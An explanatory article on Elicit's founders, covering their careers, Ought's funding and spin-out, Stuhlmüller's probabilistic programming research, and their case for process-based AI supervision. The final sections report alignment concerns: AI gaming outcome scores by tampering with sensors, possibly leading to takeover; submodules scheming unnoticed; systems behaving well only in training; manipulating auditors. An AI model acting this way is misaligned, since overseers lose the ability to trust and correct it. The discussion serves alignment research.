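# Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Elicit: careers, research and public views

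## Their careers and their roles at Ought and Elicit

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun lead Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant. When a user asks a question, the software searches the scientific literature, extracts data from the papers it finds and writes an answer with citations. Elicit grew out of Ought, a nonprofit laboratory that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when those systems are very capable. Stuhlmüller, the chief executive, came from cognitive science, and Byun, the chief operating officer, came from finance and marketing.

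### Stuhlmüller before Ought

Stuhlmüller grew up in Germany and wanted to work on AI well before there was an obvious way to do it. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 podcast interview with both founders, he recalled library books on QBasic, an old programming language for beginners, and said some of them discussed how to write a chatbot. After school he spent a year on a startup, planning to get rich and then use the money to influence the course of AI. He did not get rich, so he went to university and chose cognitive science, the closest subject to AI he could find. His bachelor's thesis at the University of Osnabrück dates from 2009.

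Stuhlmüller then did a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Elicit's *Our team*, he worked there in the group of Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models human thinking as inference under uncertainty. MIT's record of his thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* (2015), lists Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman as advisers. Stuhlmüller later joined Goodman's lab at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher. He also co-created WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models.

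Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that he didn't want a faculty job, the usual next step, because he wanted to build tools that help people reason and make decisions, and academics can't easily hire great engineers or plan beyond the next paper. *Dialog Markets*, one of his technical reports from 2016, illustrates the kind of tool he had in mind. According to his personal site, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, people would post a vague question ("What career is right for me?") with a reward, and humans and machines would earn shares of the reward by asking useful follow-up questions or offering answers. The hard part was deciding how much of the reward each contribution deserved.

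Stuhlmüller pursued a startup for a while but concluded that it was too early, because nobody yet knew how to get machines to reason well enough to sell the result. A nonprofit lab could do research in the meantime.

### The founding of Ought

Accounts of Ought's founding give either 2017 or 2018. The most useful evidence comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, an early funder that recommended $525,000 for Ought in May 2018. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* calls Ought "a new 501(c)(3) organization" (a tax-exempt charity under US law) and names Stuhlmüller alone as the founder. But it also credits him with research, prototypes, tests, basic organizational set-up and public talks at Stanford and the University of Southern California, all before the grant. The footnotes cite web pages as they stood in December 2017, including the site of StartX, a Stanford-linked startup accelerator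 that had accepted Ought. It seems safe to say that the project was under way by the end of 2017 and that the money to hire people came in 2018, so the founding date depends on which of those one counts.

Open Philanthropy based the grant more on confidence in the people than on results. Its staff considered the research area important and neglected, and liked that Stuhlmüller seemed ready to change his plans. They also relied on the opinion of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised them, writing that "we trust his judgement". Christiano gave Ought a separate grant. Together, the two grants were meant to pay for up to three new employees and fund Ought for one to three years, depending on how fast it hired. Open Philanthropy considered academic papers a possible bonus.

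An early Ought staff page lists Stuhlmüller as president and board member. The other board members were Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had written several papers with Stuhlmüller. Goodman was an adviser. The rest of the team was one research engineer and an "interim head of operations", as Byun had not yet joined.

Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1 million over two years in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, when its staff described the work as research on factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small ones that people or machines can each answer without seeing the whole. With its earlier grant, that makes just under $3.12 million. EA Forum's *Ought*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a matching total of over $3.1 million as of July 2022. It also lists $5 million from the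 Future Fund, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Ought had therefore raised roughly $9 million from institutions in about four years, more than half of it from the Future Fund. That fund was tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### Byun before Ought

Byun has an economics degree from Yale, where she also had her first management job. The Org's *Jungwon Byun*, a company staff directory entry and the source for most of her career dates, lists her as head of the Elmseed Enterprise Fund from 2012 to 2013. Her title was chief executive and co-executive director, according to NextBillion's *Jungwon Byun*, a contributor's note on a site about business and development. Yale students founded Elmseed in 2001 and have run it since, giving advice and small loans to small businesses in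 New Haven (Aspen Institute, 2025). In 2013, according to Finovate, a financial technology news site, Elmseed advised 38 clients and lent a little over $13,000 to five of them.

In 2014 Byun went to Zambia to work on digital financial services for Financial Sector Deepening Zambia, an organization that tries to widen access to banking, credit and other financial services. She then worked briefly as a consultant at Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy. In 2015 she joined Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning to assess credit applicants. She stayed until 2019, and her last role there was head of growth.

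A head of growth is responsible for getting new customers at a price the company can afford. At a lender, this is a quantitative marketing job that involves choosing where to advertise, measuring how many people who see an offer apply and then take out a loan, and repeatedly testing each step. Elicit's biography of Byun says she "helped the company scale 5x in revenue and originations", originations being the loans a lender issues or arranges. This description comes from her own company and doesn't give start and end years. "Helped" is the right verb, since a lender's growth also depends on its credit models and on who supplies the money.

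Byun's route to AI has two versions, which are consistent because they concern different years. She told Latent Space that she had long wanted to found a company, and that in 2015 she became interested in AI tools for mental health that would be cheaper and more accessible than the help available to people around her. She felt that neither she nor the technology was ready, so she went into financial technology to learn how such companies work. By 2019 she wanted to build something of her own, and AI and crypto both looked interesting. The people in AI seemed a bit nicer and "maybe like slightly more trustworthy".

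The other version is in *Jungwon Byun*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. It places the turning point after her years in finance, when she became interested in the promise and risks of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. According to the profile, she found the 80,000 Hours website and podcast in 2019, the year she joined Ought, and used them to get up to speed on AI safety. An advice organization has reason to feature people it advised, and she didn't mention 80,000 Hours in the Latent Space interview. The product idea probably came before her concern with AI risk.

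### How they divided the work

A close friend introduced Byun and Stuhlmüller. Byun had read what Stuhlmüller published on Ought's website and thought it sounded like her own writing, and friends she asked for advice agreed. She wanted a partner who shared her values and had skills she lacked. The two then asked each other questions in a shared document that grew to around 50 pages. Byun also gave Stuhlmüller all her past performance reviews, but he had none to share because he had never had a job with performance reviews.

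Stuhlmüller and Byun both now use the title of co-founder for Ought as well as Elicit. They founded Elicit together, but Stuhlmüller founded Ought more than a year before Byun joined it in 2019 as chief operating officer. When the Latent Space hosts remarked that she had joined later, Stuhlmüller said that what Ought and Elicit became was so different from what he had started that it was fair to call her a co-founder.

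Byun co-wrote publications as well as managing. Stuhlmüller's publication list names her as a co-author of Ought's 2020 report about judging arguments one step at a time, a 2022 essay by the two of them, and a 2023 technical report. Their instincts about early language models differed. When Stuhlmüller spent time experimenting with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, Byun told him he was wasting it on a toy. She said in 2024 that he had been right.

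At the start of 2021 they decided to build a product. The first version of Elicit helped people make forecasts. After the release of GPT-3 it became a general research assistant, and then a tool for reviewing scientific literature, because nearly everyone who signed up asked for one. Stuhlmüller built the first prototype of the literature tool in a weekend. By his own account it was very bad, and the team printed out its worst answers and hung them on the wall as a source of shame. Byun was nervous about getting lost in an academic market, and her old job shows in how she responded. She told Latent Space she set a rule that the team would launch a feature every week, double the number of users every month and, if that didn't work, at least find out fast.

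They more or less kept the first half of the rule. In February 2024 Elicit claimed it had released a new user-facing feature nearly every week since 2021. No company can keep doubling its users every month, and by its own figures Elicit took about seventeen months to grow from 200,000 monthly users in September 2023 to 400,000 in February 2025.

### From nonprofit to company

On September 25, 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate business. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

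Ought's executives had a conflict of interest when the charity sold its main asset to Elicit, the company they led. According to a statement by Ought's board (Ought, 2023), the decision was made by Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, none of whom had a conflict of interest in the new company, and not by Stuhlmüller, who had been on the board in its early days. The three took advice from nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation. The procedure was right, though we have only the board's word that it was followed. Their independence was also only financial, since Evans had co-written papers with Stuhlmüller and Christiano had been one of Ought's first donors. The board did not publish the price or the size of the equity stake that Ought kept in Elicit.

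It said this would let Elicit raise funding and grow as a company, and did not mention the end of the Future Fund ten months earlier. Ought went nearly dormant. Its board expected minimal operations for the next few years but left open the possibility that Ought would resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

On the same day, Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding, about as much as Ought had collected from institutions by mid-2022. Fifty Years, a fund for early science and technology companies, led the round. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, the chief scientist at Google, Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. During the fundraising, many venture capitalists told the founders that researchers have no money and suggested building a legal assistant instead.

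The founders said the change was not very eventful inside the company, since the team had been working like a startup for two years. In the spring of 2024 it had 12 people, and Latent Space reported that Elicit had passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income projected over a year) four months after launch.

The next round came on February 26, 2025. Elicit raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, and its announcement confirms these figures, which had circulated in the press. The venture firms Spark Capital and Footwork led the round, and three earlier investors joined. The two rounds total $31 million. Elicit said it would use the 2025 money to expand beyond academic research and sell tools for evidence-based decisions to organizations in many industries. The company's list of posts, which runs to November 2, 2026, shows no later round.

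### Life sciences, and who does what in 2026

In practice, Elicit narrowed its focus from "many industries" to one. "Our focus today is life sciences," Stuhlmüller writes in *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, his biography for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. In line with this focus, Elicit added search over 545,000 clinical trials in July 2025 and that October completed a security audit of the kind drug companies ask for before uploading data. In April 2026, Elicit reported more than 500 conversations with top pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers.

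Byun explained the business in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview with both founders. The host, Nathan Labenz, said seven of the top 20 life sciences companies were customers. Byun said most of the work is with scientists at the start of drug development, who might want to rank thousands of genes as possible drug targets. Some is with the teams that prepare a drug's launch and have to justify every claim about it to regulators and to whoever pays for the drug. The company aims its commercial effort at these customers, but academics and other individuals remain the largest group of users.

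Elicit's staff page still lists Stuhlmüller as chief executive and Byun as chief operating officer. The company has grown to 26 listed people, six of them in sales and marketing. It has separate heads of operations, sales and engineering, which suggests that Byun's job involves less office management than her title implies. In the 2026 interview she answered the questions about customers and markets and described how the company had spent a year rebuilding its product around AI agents. In August 2026 she was Elicit's only representative in KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?*, a public television program about AI in scientific research.

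Stuhlmüller sets company strategy and has stayed involved in the research. A few days before the Cognitive Revolution interview, he uploaded to Elicit an old workshop paper of his that he knew he hadn't done well, and had the software redo some of the computational experiments in about ten minutes. When Labenz asked how AI companies should supervise their models' reasoning, Byun offered "a high level take" and left the technical answer to Stuhlmüller.

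## Stuhlmüller's research on probabilistic programming

Until about 2016, most of Stuhlmüller's papers dealt with probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its outputs. For example, a program that flips three fair coins and returns the number of heads has a 1/8 chance of returning 0, a 3/8 chance of returning 1, a 3/8 chance of returning 2 and a 1/8 chance of returning 3.

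These programs become useful with conditioning, which means updating a distribution by keeping only the possibilities that fit an observation. Here is a two-coin example adapted from WebPPL's *Conditioning*, a documentation page for the language Stuhlmüller built with Noah Goodman:

```
var twoCoins = function() {
  var first = flip(0.5)
  var second = flip(0.5)
  condition(first || second)
  return first
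}
```

The `condition` line encodes the observation that at least one coin landed heads (`||` means "or"). Two flips have four equally likely outcomes, and this line rules out tails-tails. The first coin is heads in two of the remaining three, so the program's answer is 2/3, up from 1/2 before the observation. The programmer only has to write down how causes produce data, and a general algorithm infers the causes from the data.

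In his thesis, Stuhlmüller proposed probabilistic programming as "a productive metaphor for understanding cognition". On this view, a concept like "tree" or "house" is a small program that generates examples made of nested parts. Learning the concept means inferring the program. He had initial experimental evidence that people generalize from examples in a similar way.

### How WebPPL works

WebPPL is a small language embedded in JavaScript, so its models run in a web browser. Goodman and Stuhlmüller build it step by step in their 2014 online book, *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*. The language has no loops and doesn't let variables be reassigned, but it allows recursion (functions that call themselves), so it can still express any computation.

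Such a language is hard to build because an inference algorithm has to control the random choices. It may need to run the program with a coin landing heads, then go back to the flip and try tails. Ordinary functions don't permit this, because a function call returns once and the program moves on.

WebPPL solves this by automatically rewriting every program in continuation-passing style. A continuation is a function that contains the rest of the computation from a given point. In the rewritten program, each function passes its result to a continuation instead of returning it. When the program reaches `flip`, the inference algorithm therefore receives a continuation that it can store, call with heads, and later call again with tails.

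Enumeration is the simplest algorithm built on this. At each random choice it adds one future to a list for every possible value, along with its probability so far, and it works through the list until it is empty. For the two coins, that takes four runs. The algorithm discards one, adds up the probabilities of the others by return value and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

Each extra coin doubles the number of runs, so enumeration soon becomes impractical. *Models with large state spaces*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of a program that draws four random lines and favors drawings that resemble a target picture. The program has more than a trillion possible runs. In the first runs that enumeration reaches, every line starts from the same corner pixel and none overlaps the target.

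Particle filtering explores a sample of the runs. It starts many copies of the program and runs each one until it reaches a piece of evidence. There the algorithm stores the copy's continuation and weights the copy by how well it fits the evidence. It then draws a new set of copies in proportion to those weights, which tends to replace bad guesses with duplicates of good ones, and resumes the new copies from where they stopped. This suits problems where evidence arrives bit by bit, such as tracking a plane by radar. Its weakness is that a copy can't revise its earlier choices.

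Markov chain Monte Carlo does revise them. It begins with one complete run, picks one of its random choices, redraws it and continues from there to get a slightly different run. A formula then determines whether the algorithm keeps the new run or goes back to the old one, so that over many repetitions it visits each possible run in proportion to its probability.

After redrawing an early random choice, the algorithm can reuse the later ones only if it knows which choice in the new run corresponds to which in the old. Wingate, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had solved this in *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation* (2011), the forerunner of WebPPL. Their compiler names each random choice based on its position in the run, and a database stores the values under those names. The method can turn almost any language into a probabilistic one,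 and they demonstrated it on Matlab and on a version of Church, an earlier probabilistic language. WebPPL applies this rewrite for names along with the one for continuations.

The 2011 method was simple but slow because it reran the whole program for every small change. In *C3*, Ritchie, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) combined continuations with stored results of earlier function calls, so that only the affected part runs again. This made each change 20 to 100 times faster on several common models.

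### One person inferring what another infers

In *Reasoning about Reasoning by Nested Conditioning*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014) put conditioning inside the model, whereas in statistics a person normally conditions a finished model. In a language like WebPPL, inference is a function, so a program can call it while running and use the inner inference to represent someone else's thinking. For example, a program can represent Alice working out what Bob will conclude as one inference, with Bob's reasoning as a second inference inside it.

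Their coordination game shows how this works. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two bars but can't communicate. Each favors bar A with probability 0.55, perhaps because it is a little more popular. Alice picks a bar according to this preference, simulates Bob's choice and conditions on the two being the same. If she thinks Bob will go to A with probability p, her own probability of going there is

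p′ = 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.45(1 − p))

The numerator is the probability that both pick A, and the denominator is the probability that they pick the same bar. If Bob just follows his preference, p is 0.55 and Alice's probability of picking A rises to 0.3025/0.505, or about 0.60. If Bob simulates an Alice who reasons this way, his probability of picking A is about 0.65. Each further level of simulation multiplies the odds of A by 11/9, so the probability tends to 1.

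| Levels of reasoning | Probability of choosing A | Chance of meeting, if both reason this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A weak shared preference can grow into near-certain agreement even though they don't communicate. This takes many levels of reasoning, however, and people don't reason twenty levels deep about where to have a drink. The game goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked students to name a time and place to meet in New York without conferring. Corpora Lab's *Reasoning about Reasoning* recounts that most of them chose Grand Central Station at noon. The model can produce that result with one or two levels only if the initial preference for Grand Central is strong.

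The climb is also gradual because the program models Alice's choice as a random draw from a distribution. A person who simply maximized the chance of meeting would go to A every time after a single level, because 0.55 is more than 0.45. Alice's inference also conditions on agreement, so it keeps only the possibilities in which they meet, although the real chance of meeting after one level is only 0.52. The program is therefore better read as a model of how she chooses than of what she should expect to happen.

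The most direct support for nested models of this kind comes from language. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) modeled a listener who reasons about how a speaker chooses what to say. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who knew they all were would have said so. That inference should weaken if the listener knows the speaker has looked at only a few apples. The model predicts this effect, and its predictions fit people's judgments well in two experiments. An earlier version of the paper won the Cognitive Science Society's 2012 prize for computational modeling of language.

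### Why nesting is costly

An outer inference considers many possibilities, and the inner inference may have to run from scratch for each one. In the bar game, Alice considers two bars and simulates Bob for each. Each simulated Bob also considers two bars and simulates another Alice for each, and so on. With plain enumeration, twenty levels require about a million simulations at the lowest level, nearly all of which repeat the same calculation.

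Sampling runs into a similar problem. In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018), Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate extended the approach from single decisions to planning over time. In their example, a chaser hunts a runner through a map of Bremen. For each route the chaser might take, their program samples a batch of routes for the runner, who is in turn imagining the chaser. With 100 samples at each level, two levels need 10,000 samples and three need a million. In 2021, *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning* still described inference in nested programs as computationally demanding, with a limited choice of algorithms.

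Stuhlmüller and Goodman had proposed a remedy in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012). Dynamic programming means solving each distinct subproblem once and reusing the answer. The twenty-level game has only about twenty distinct subproblems, one per level, so it needs about twenty simulations instead of a million.

Storing answers isn't enough when a subproblem depends on itself, as when Alice simulates Bob and Bob simulates Alice with no fixed stopping point. To handle this, the algorithm first maps which distributions depend on which. It then turns the map into a system of equations and solves it by repeated substitution.

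Corpora Lab's variation on the game shows what such equations look like. Here Bob thinks about Alice only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows his own preference. Alice's probability depends on Bob's and Bob's on Alice's, which gives two equations with two unknowns. Start with 0.55 for Bob, compute Alice's value, put it back into Bob's equation, and after a few rounds the numbers settle at about 0.61 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. (Corpora Lab got its figure for Alice from its own checking tool, POPACheck.)

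The dynamic programming method works only for discrete choices, and it saves time only where subproblems recur. It is ideal for a choice between two bars, but it helps little when a chaser can take any of countless routes through Bremen, because the same subproblem will hardly ever come up twice.

Stuhlmüller worked on two other ways to speed up inference, neither specific to nesting. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) presents a method that does much of the computation in advance, by learning to run a model backwards from observations to likely causes. Before the learned inverse is accurate, it can still propose changes for a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm to accept or reject as usual. The other method, from 2015, first solves a coarse version of a problem and then fills in detail. He and his co-authors called their evidence for it preliminary.

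### Preferences of people who make mistakes

Working out what people want from what they do also means making inferences about their reasoning. The standard method assumes that people choose roughly the best option for themselves, and infers which preferences would make their observed choices the best ones. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman dropped this assumption because people often have false beliefs and fail to stick to their plans.

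Suppose a woman walks past a noodle bar to a café across town, finds it closed and goes home hungry. An algorithm that assumes she knew the café was closed has to conclude that she likes long walks or dislikes noodles. It can't infer the obvious explanation, that she wanted to eat at the café and had the wrong opening hours.

Inconsistent plans cause similar trouble. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. In one simple version, its value is the reward divided by one plus the delay in days. Ten dollars today is then worth 10 and fifteen tomorrow is worth 7.5, so the person prefers the ten. Ten days earlier, the same rewards are worth about 0.91 and 1.25, so the person prefers the fifteen. Someone who discounts this way sincerely plans to wait and then doesn't. An algorithm that assumes consistency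 will treat the lapse as the true preference, which matters if it is choosing what to show someone who has been scrolling for an hour longer than they intended.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that models a planner who can have false beliefs and discount the future inconsistently, then conditioned it on what a person did. This gives a joint distribution over the person's preferences, beliefs and biases. An ordinary preference combined with an ordinary mistake may then explain a choice that would imply a strange preference if the person planned perfectly.

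They also showed human subjects the same choices and asked them to infer the preferences. Like the model, the subjects explained choices by systematic departures from optimal behavior, and they seemed to allow for these when judging what the person wanted. This is evidence that the model captures how people interpret each other, but weaker evidence that the inferred preferences are correct, because people can misjudge each other too. It is rarely possible to tell from a single choice whether someone had an unusual taste or a mistaken belief, so the model's inference depends heavily on its starting assumptions about which is more common. More observations of the same person would help.

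Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan turned this line of work into an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a resource page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, recommends the textbook for its models of human bias and limited rationality. Readers need only basic programming knowledge, and can edit and run every model in the browser. The agents in these models plan by simulating their future selves, and the simulation can be biased, as when an agent simulates a future self with more willpower than it will have.

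### Use in 2025 and 2026, and what carried over

Researchers still build on this work. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, developed rules for simplifying diagrams of probabilistic reasoning and applied them to the bar game. The awkward step in conditioning is rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which nested conditioning repeats at every level. Their rules merge the nested rescalings into one. For the bar game, this gives a closed formula that can be calculated without simulation. The original preferences are raised to a power that grows by one with each level, then rescaled once. Three levels give 0.55⁴ / (0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴), or about 0.69.

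*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), which Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues wrote with Tenenbaum, one of Stuhlmüller's thesis advisers, is more critical. They object that WebPPL makes it easy to write a program that looks right and gives a wrong answer. They do credit the 2014 paper with showing why probabilistic programs suit social reasoning better than Bayesian networks, an older kind of model that draws causes and effects as a fixed diagram. A single diagram can represent what Alice thinks, but not what Alice thinks Bob thinks.

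In their example, adapted from the agents textbook, Ali picks a bar that is good and close to his office. Zoe wants to find him but doesn't know where he went. A natural-looking WebPPL program draws a bar for each of them and adds 10 to the score of any run in which the bars match. Scores are logarithms, so those runs get about 22,000 times more weight, and the program's output is that the two will almost certainly meet. Zoe has no way to bring that about. The extra weight was supposed to influence only her choice, but it also changed where Ali went, because WebPPL doesn't track whose choice each random variable represents.

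Chandra and colleagues' own language, memo, marks which agent thinks and which chooses, and it will not run the faulty program. Several laboratories now use memo for research on social reasoning. The criticism is more about WebPPL's lack of safeguards than about what it can express, since Chandra and colleagues say memo programs translate almost one-to-one into WebPPL. But the lack of safeguards is a serious problem in a tool meant for modeling minds, and they note that even experienced programmers commonly make this mistake.

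Stuhlmüller has since moved on to other work. On his personal site, he writes that an interest in what makes a good decision is common to all his work, and that the early research "still informs how I think about building AI that reasons well". He doesn't say which parts of the research do, but the most likely is the habit of writing reasoning down as a program made of small explicit steps, which is also how factored cognition works.

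## The case for supervising how AI reasons

Ought set out to study factored cognition, which means splitting hard questions into smaller ones. James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, gave an example in August 2022, when Ought's staff took questions on the EA Forum. His example question was whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Brady split this into a question about the participants and another about the researchers. The answer for the participants depends on whether there was a placebo and whether they could tell they were getting it. To find out whether there was a placebo, the software picks out the paragraphs that might mention one and asks a model whether each paragraph does. The model needs only that paragraph, and it can answer with a confidence level and the phrases it relied on.

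A person can check such an answer in seconds, which isn't true of most expert advice. In an earlier talk, Stuhlmüller used the question of whether to have laser eye surgery. One answer is no, because of the risk of complications, and another is yes, because the surgery pays for itself over ten years. If the experts care only about the score you give their answers, you need to score them accurately. You can't wait ten years to see who was right, and you don't know enough to follow all their reasoning, but you can check whether they summarized a clinical trial correctly. Stuhlmüller wanted to reward experts, human or machine, for good answers to small questions like that, and build up from those answers to the big question.

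In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun turned this idea into a position on how to build AI. They put AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimize an outcome-based system as a whole on how good its final results look, while a process-based system consists of steps people can understand, each supervised directly. An outcome-based system for answering questions could be a single neural network that learns to turn questions into answers. A process-based one would use separate models to write search queries, extract passages and summarize them, each trained for its own job on human demonstrations or feedback.

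Building an AI system from separate parts doesn't guarantee that people can understand what each part does. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has one network that looks like a model of the world and others that evaluate positions and suggest moves. But training adjusts all of them together to win games, so the "world model" doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognize.

Stuhlmüller and Byun say the essay contains "almost no new ideas", and they give most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, who was then a researcher at DeepMind. Their contribution was to assemble the ideas into a case for acting early.

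### Tasks without outcome data

The first argument is about usefulness. Outcome data are easy to collect when the task is to keep people watching videos or persuade them in a short conversation, but hard or impossible to collect for forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades, choosing a policy or doing alignment research. Training on outcomes will therefore make AI good at persuasion sooner than at long-term planning. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to change these differential capabilities, meaning how good AI is at some tasks relative to others.

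Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people already trust some things before seeing results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules. But engineers understand modules partly because they test them, which is a kind of small-scale outcome data. The example supports process supervision where somebody can check the small steps and those steps add up to the large task.

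Stuhlmüller and Byun call whether the steps add up "the fundamental problem to solve". A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone knows the right processes for models to follow, and in the summer of 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued more broadly that factorization, or splitting up hard problems, tends not to work. Byun replied that trading real-world examples for and against factorization would be "an endless and uninteresting game", and that she would rather discuss how to build better systems. She was right that examples would not settle the question, but her reply left it open for experiments to answer.

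### Safety without a final score

The second premise is that process-based systems are safer. Outcome measures capture whether things seem good, which is not quite the same as whether they are good. As AI gets more capable, more optimization goes into scoring well on the measure. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is an easier way to a high score, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that to happen eventually, and it could end in an AI takeover. If instead every component has a small job that people understand, and nobody optimizes the whole system on its results, there is no final score to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun head this argument "safety by construction", but in the text they write only that "we may be able to avoid this failure mode".

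Supervising reasoning still involves local scores. In Ought's question session, Yonatan Cale, a software developer, objected that the submodules might be misaligned too. Stuhlmüller answered that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and are easier to inspect, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect plenty of relevant feedback and to probe a model for failures. He conceded that Ought couldn't avoid end-to-end training entirely, since "it's ML's magic juice", but thought that even reducing it would help.

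Cale also worried that the assembled system might be very effective at something people didn't intend. Stuhlmüller answered that people, with AI help, would build the system from parts they understood, and could trust it because they had reasoned about it in advance. He didn't rely on limiting the system to advice, because he saw little difference between advice and action for a very capable AI.

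Ivan Vendrov objected under the essay that it is hard to reason about a big assembly in advance. He thought he could probably predict the failures of a system optimized for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. It is also easier to automate the search for inputs that break a machine-learning system. So people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome. This argument is good for systems that will work in conditions like those they were trained in. It is weaker for thirty-year forecasts, where no outcome is available in time, and for systems capable enough to behave well only during training. Stuhlmüller worried mainly about such systems, because people can't tell from a final score whether a system has good intentions or is only acting as if it does.

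Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), but it is mostly about a different proposal, described by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In that proposal, an AI thinks in isolation for any length of time and then proposes one step. An auditor judges the step before it has any effect on the world, and training uses only that judgment. Byrnes thought that Stuhlmüller and Byun's version depended instead on limiting how much hidden processing happens inside each step, and he said he wouldn't discuss that version.

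He granted that Karnofsky's version would stop training from rewarding real-world grabs for power, though it might teach the AI to manipulate its auditors, which he considered much less bad. But an AI that learns to think well inside a step could still acquire long-term goals and act on them once it had the chance. He wrote that limiting the hidden thinking would remove this worry, but he would then doubt that the AI could do much useful work. The same dilemma applies to Stuhlmüller and Byun's version, which he had set aside.

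He named Stuhlmüller and Byun as people he disagreed with about the drawbacks of supervising an AI's reasoning. In one of his examples, an AI designing an airplane proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory tempers steel at. The auditor can't tell whether this is the best next step or one of a thousand similar ones without redoing much of the design work. An AI that learns only from such audits also has no reason to make a good move that its supervisors can't understand, like the 37th move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol.

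Stuhlmüller had never claimed that the method had no drawbacks. He thought splitting tasks up might be safer, provided it could "scale as well as end-to-end training". Byrnes thought the drawbacks would be small or nonexistent with the AI of 2023 and large with AI capable enough to transform the world.

### Lock-in and the race

Stuhlmüller and Byun think it's urgent to supervise how AI reasons because the alternative, training end to end, is hard to reverse. They admit that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. A team starts with a sensible decomposition, then adjusts all the parts to raise an overall score, and soon the parts no longer mean anything on their own.

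They hoped that a process-based system could resist this pressure. If one part of the system suggested changing some weights to improve overall results, another part would review the suggestion and reject it, because every component is supposed to keep a role that makes sense by itself. Vendrov asked why the people running such a system would include that rule when they were under strong pressure to optimize for results. Another commenter suggested they would have a selfish reason to include it, because a system tuned only to an outcome may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

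Vendrov thought economics was a better hope for process-based systems. A company could build a robot arm from a general vision network and a general action network, and share their training costs with many other users. That would keep systems modular as long as training is the main expense, although each module might still be outcome-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun had already conceded part of his objection, writing that their story applies only to individual systems, assumes a fairly sharp line between parts with clear roles and parts without, and makes process a much weaker attractor than outcomes.

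In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that either process-based or outcome-based systems could still become dominant. Most software used little machine learning, and used it for small, separate steps. But in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones, and DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun didn't think process-based systems had to prevail everywhere. If early advanced AI caused trouble, they expected people to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided that someone had already learned to build good ones. They therefore thought that work needed to start right away.

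### What Ought's experiments found

Ought first tested factored cognition on people. In one setup, a judge who hadn't read the article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert gave an honest answer and another tried to deceive the judge, who asked smaller and smaller questions until it was possible to choose between the answers by comparing quotations.

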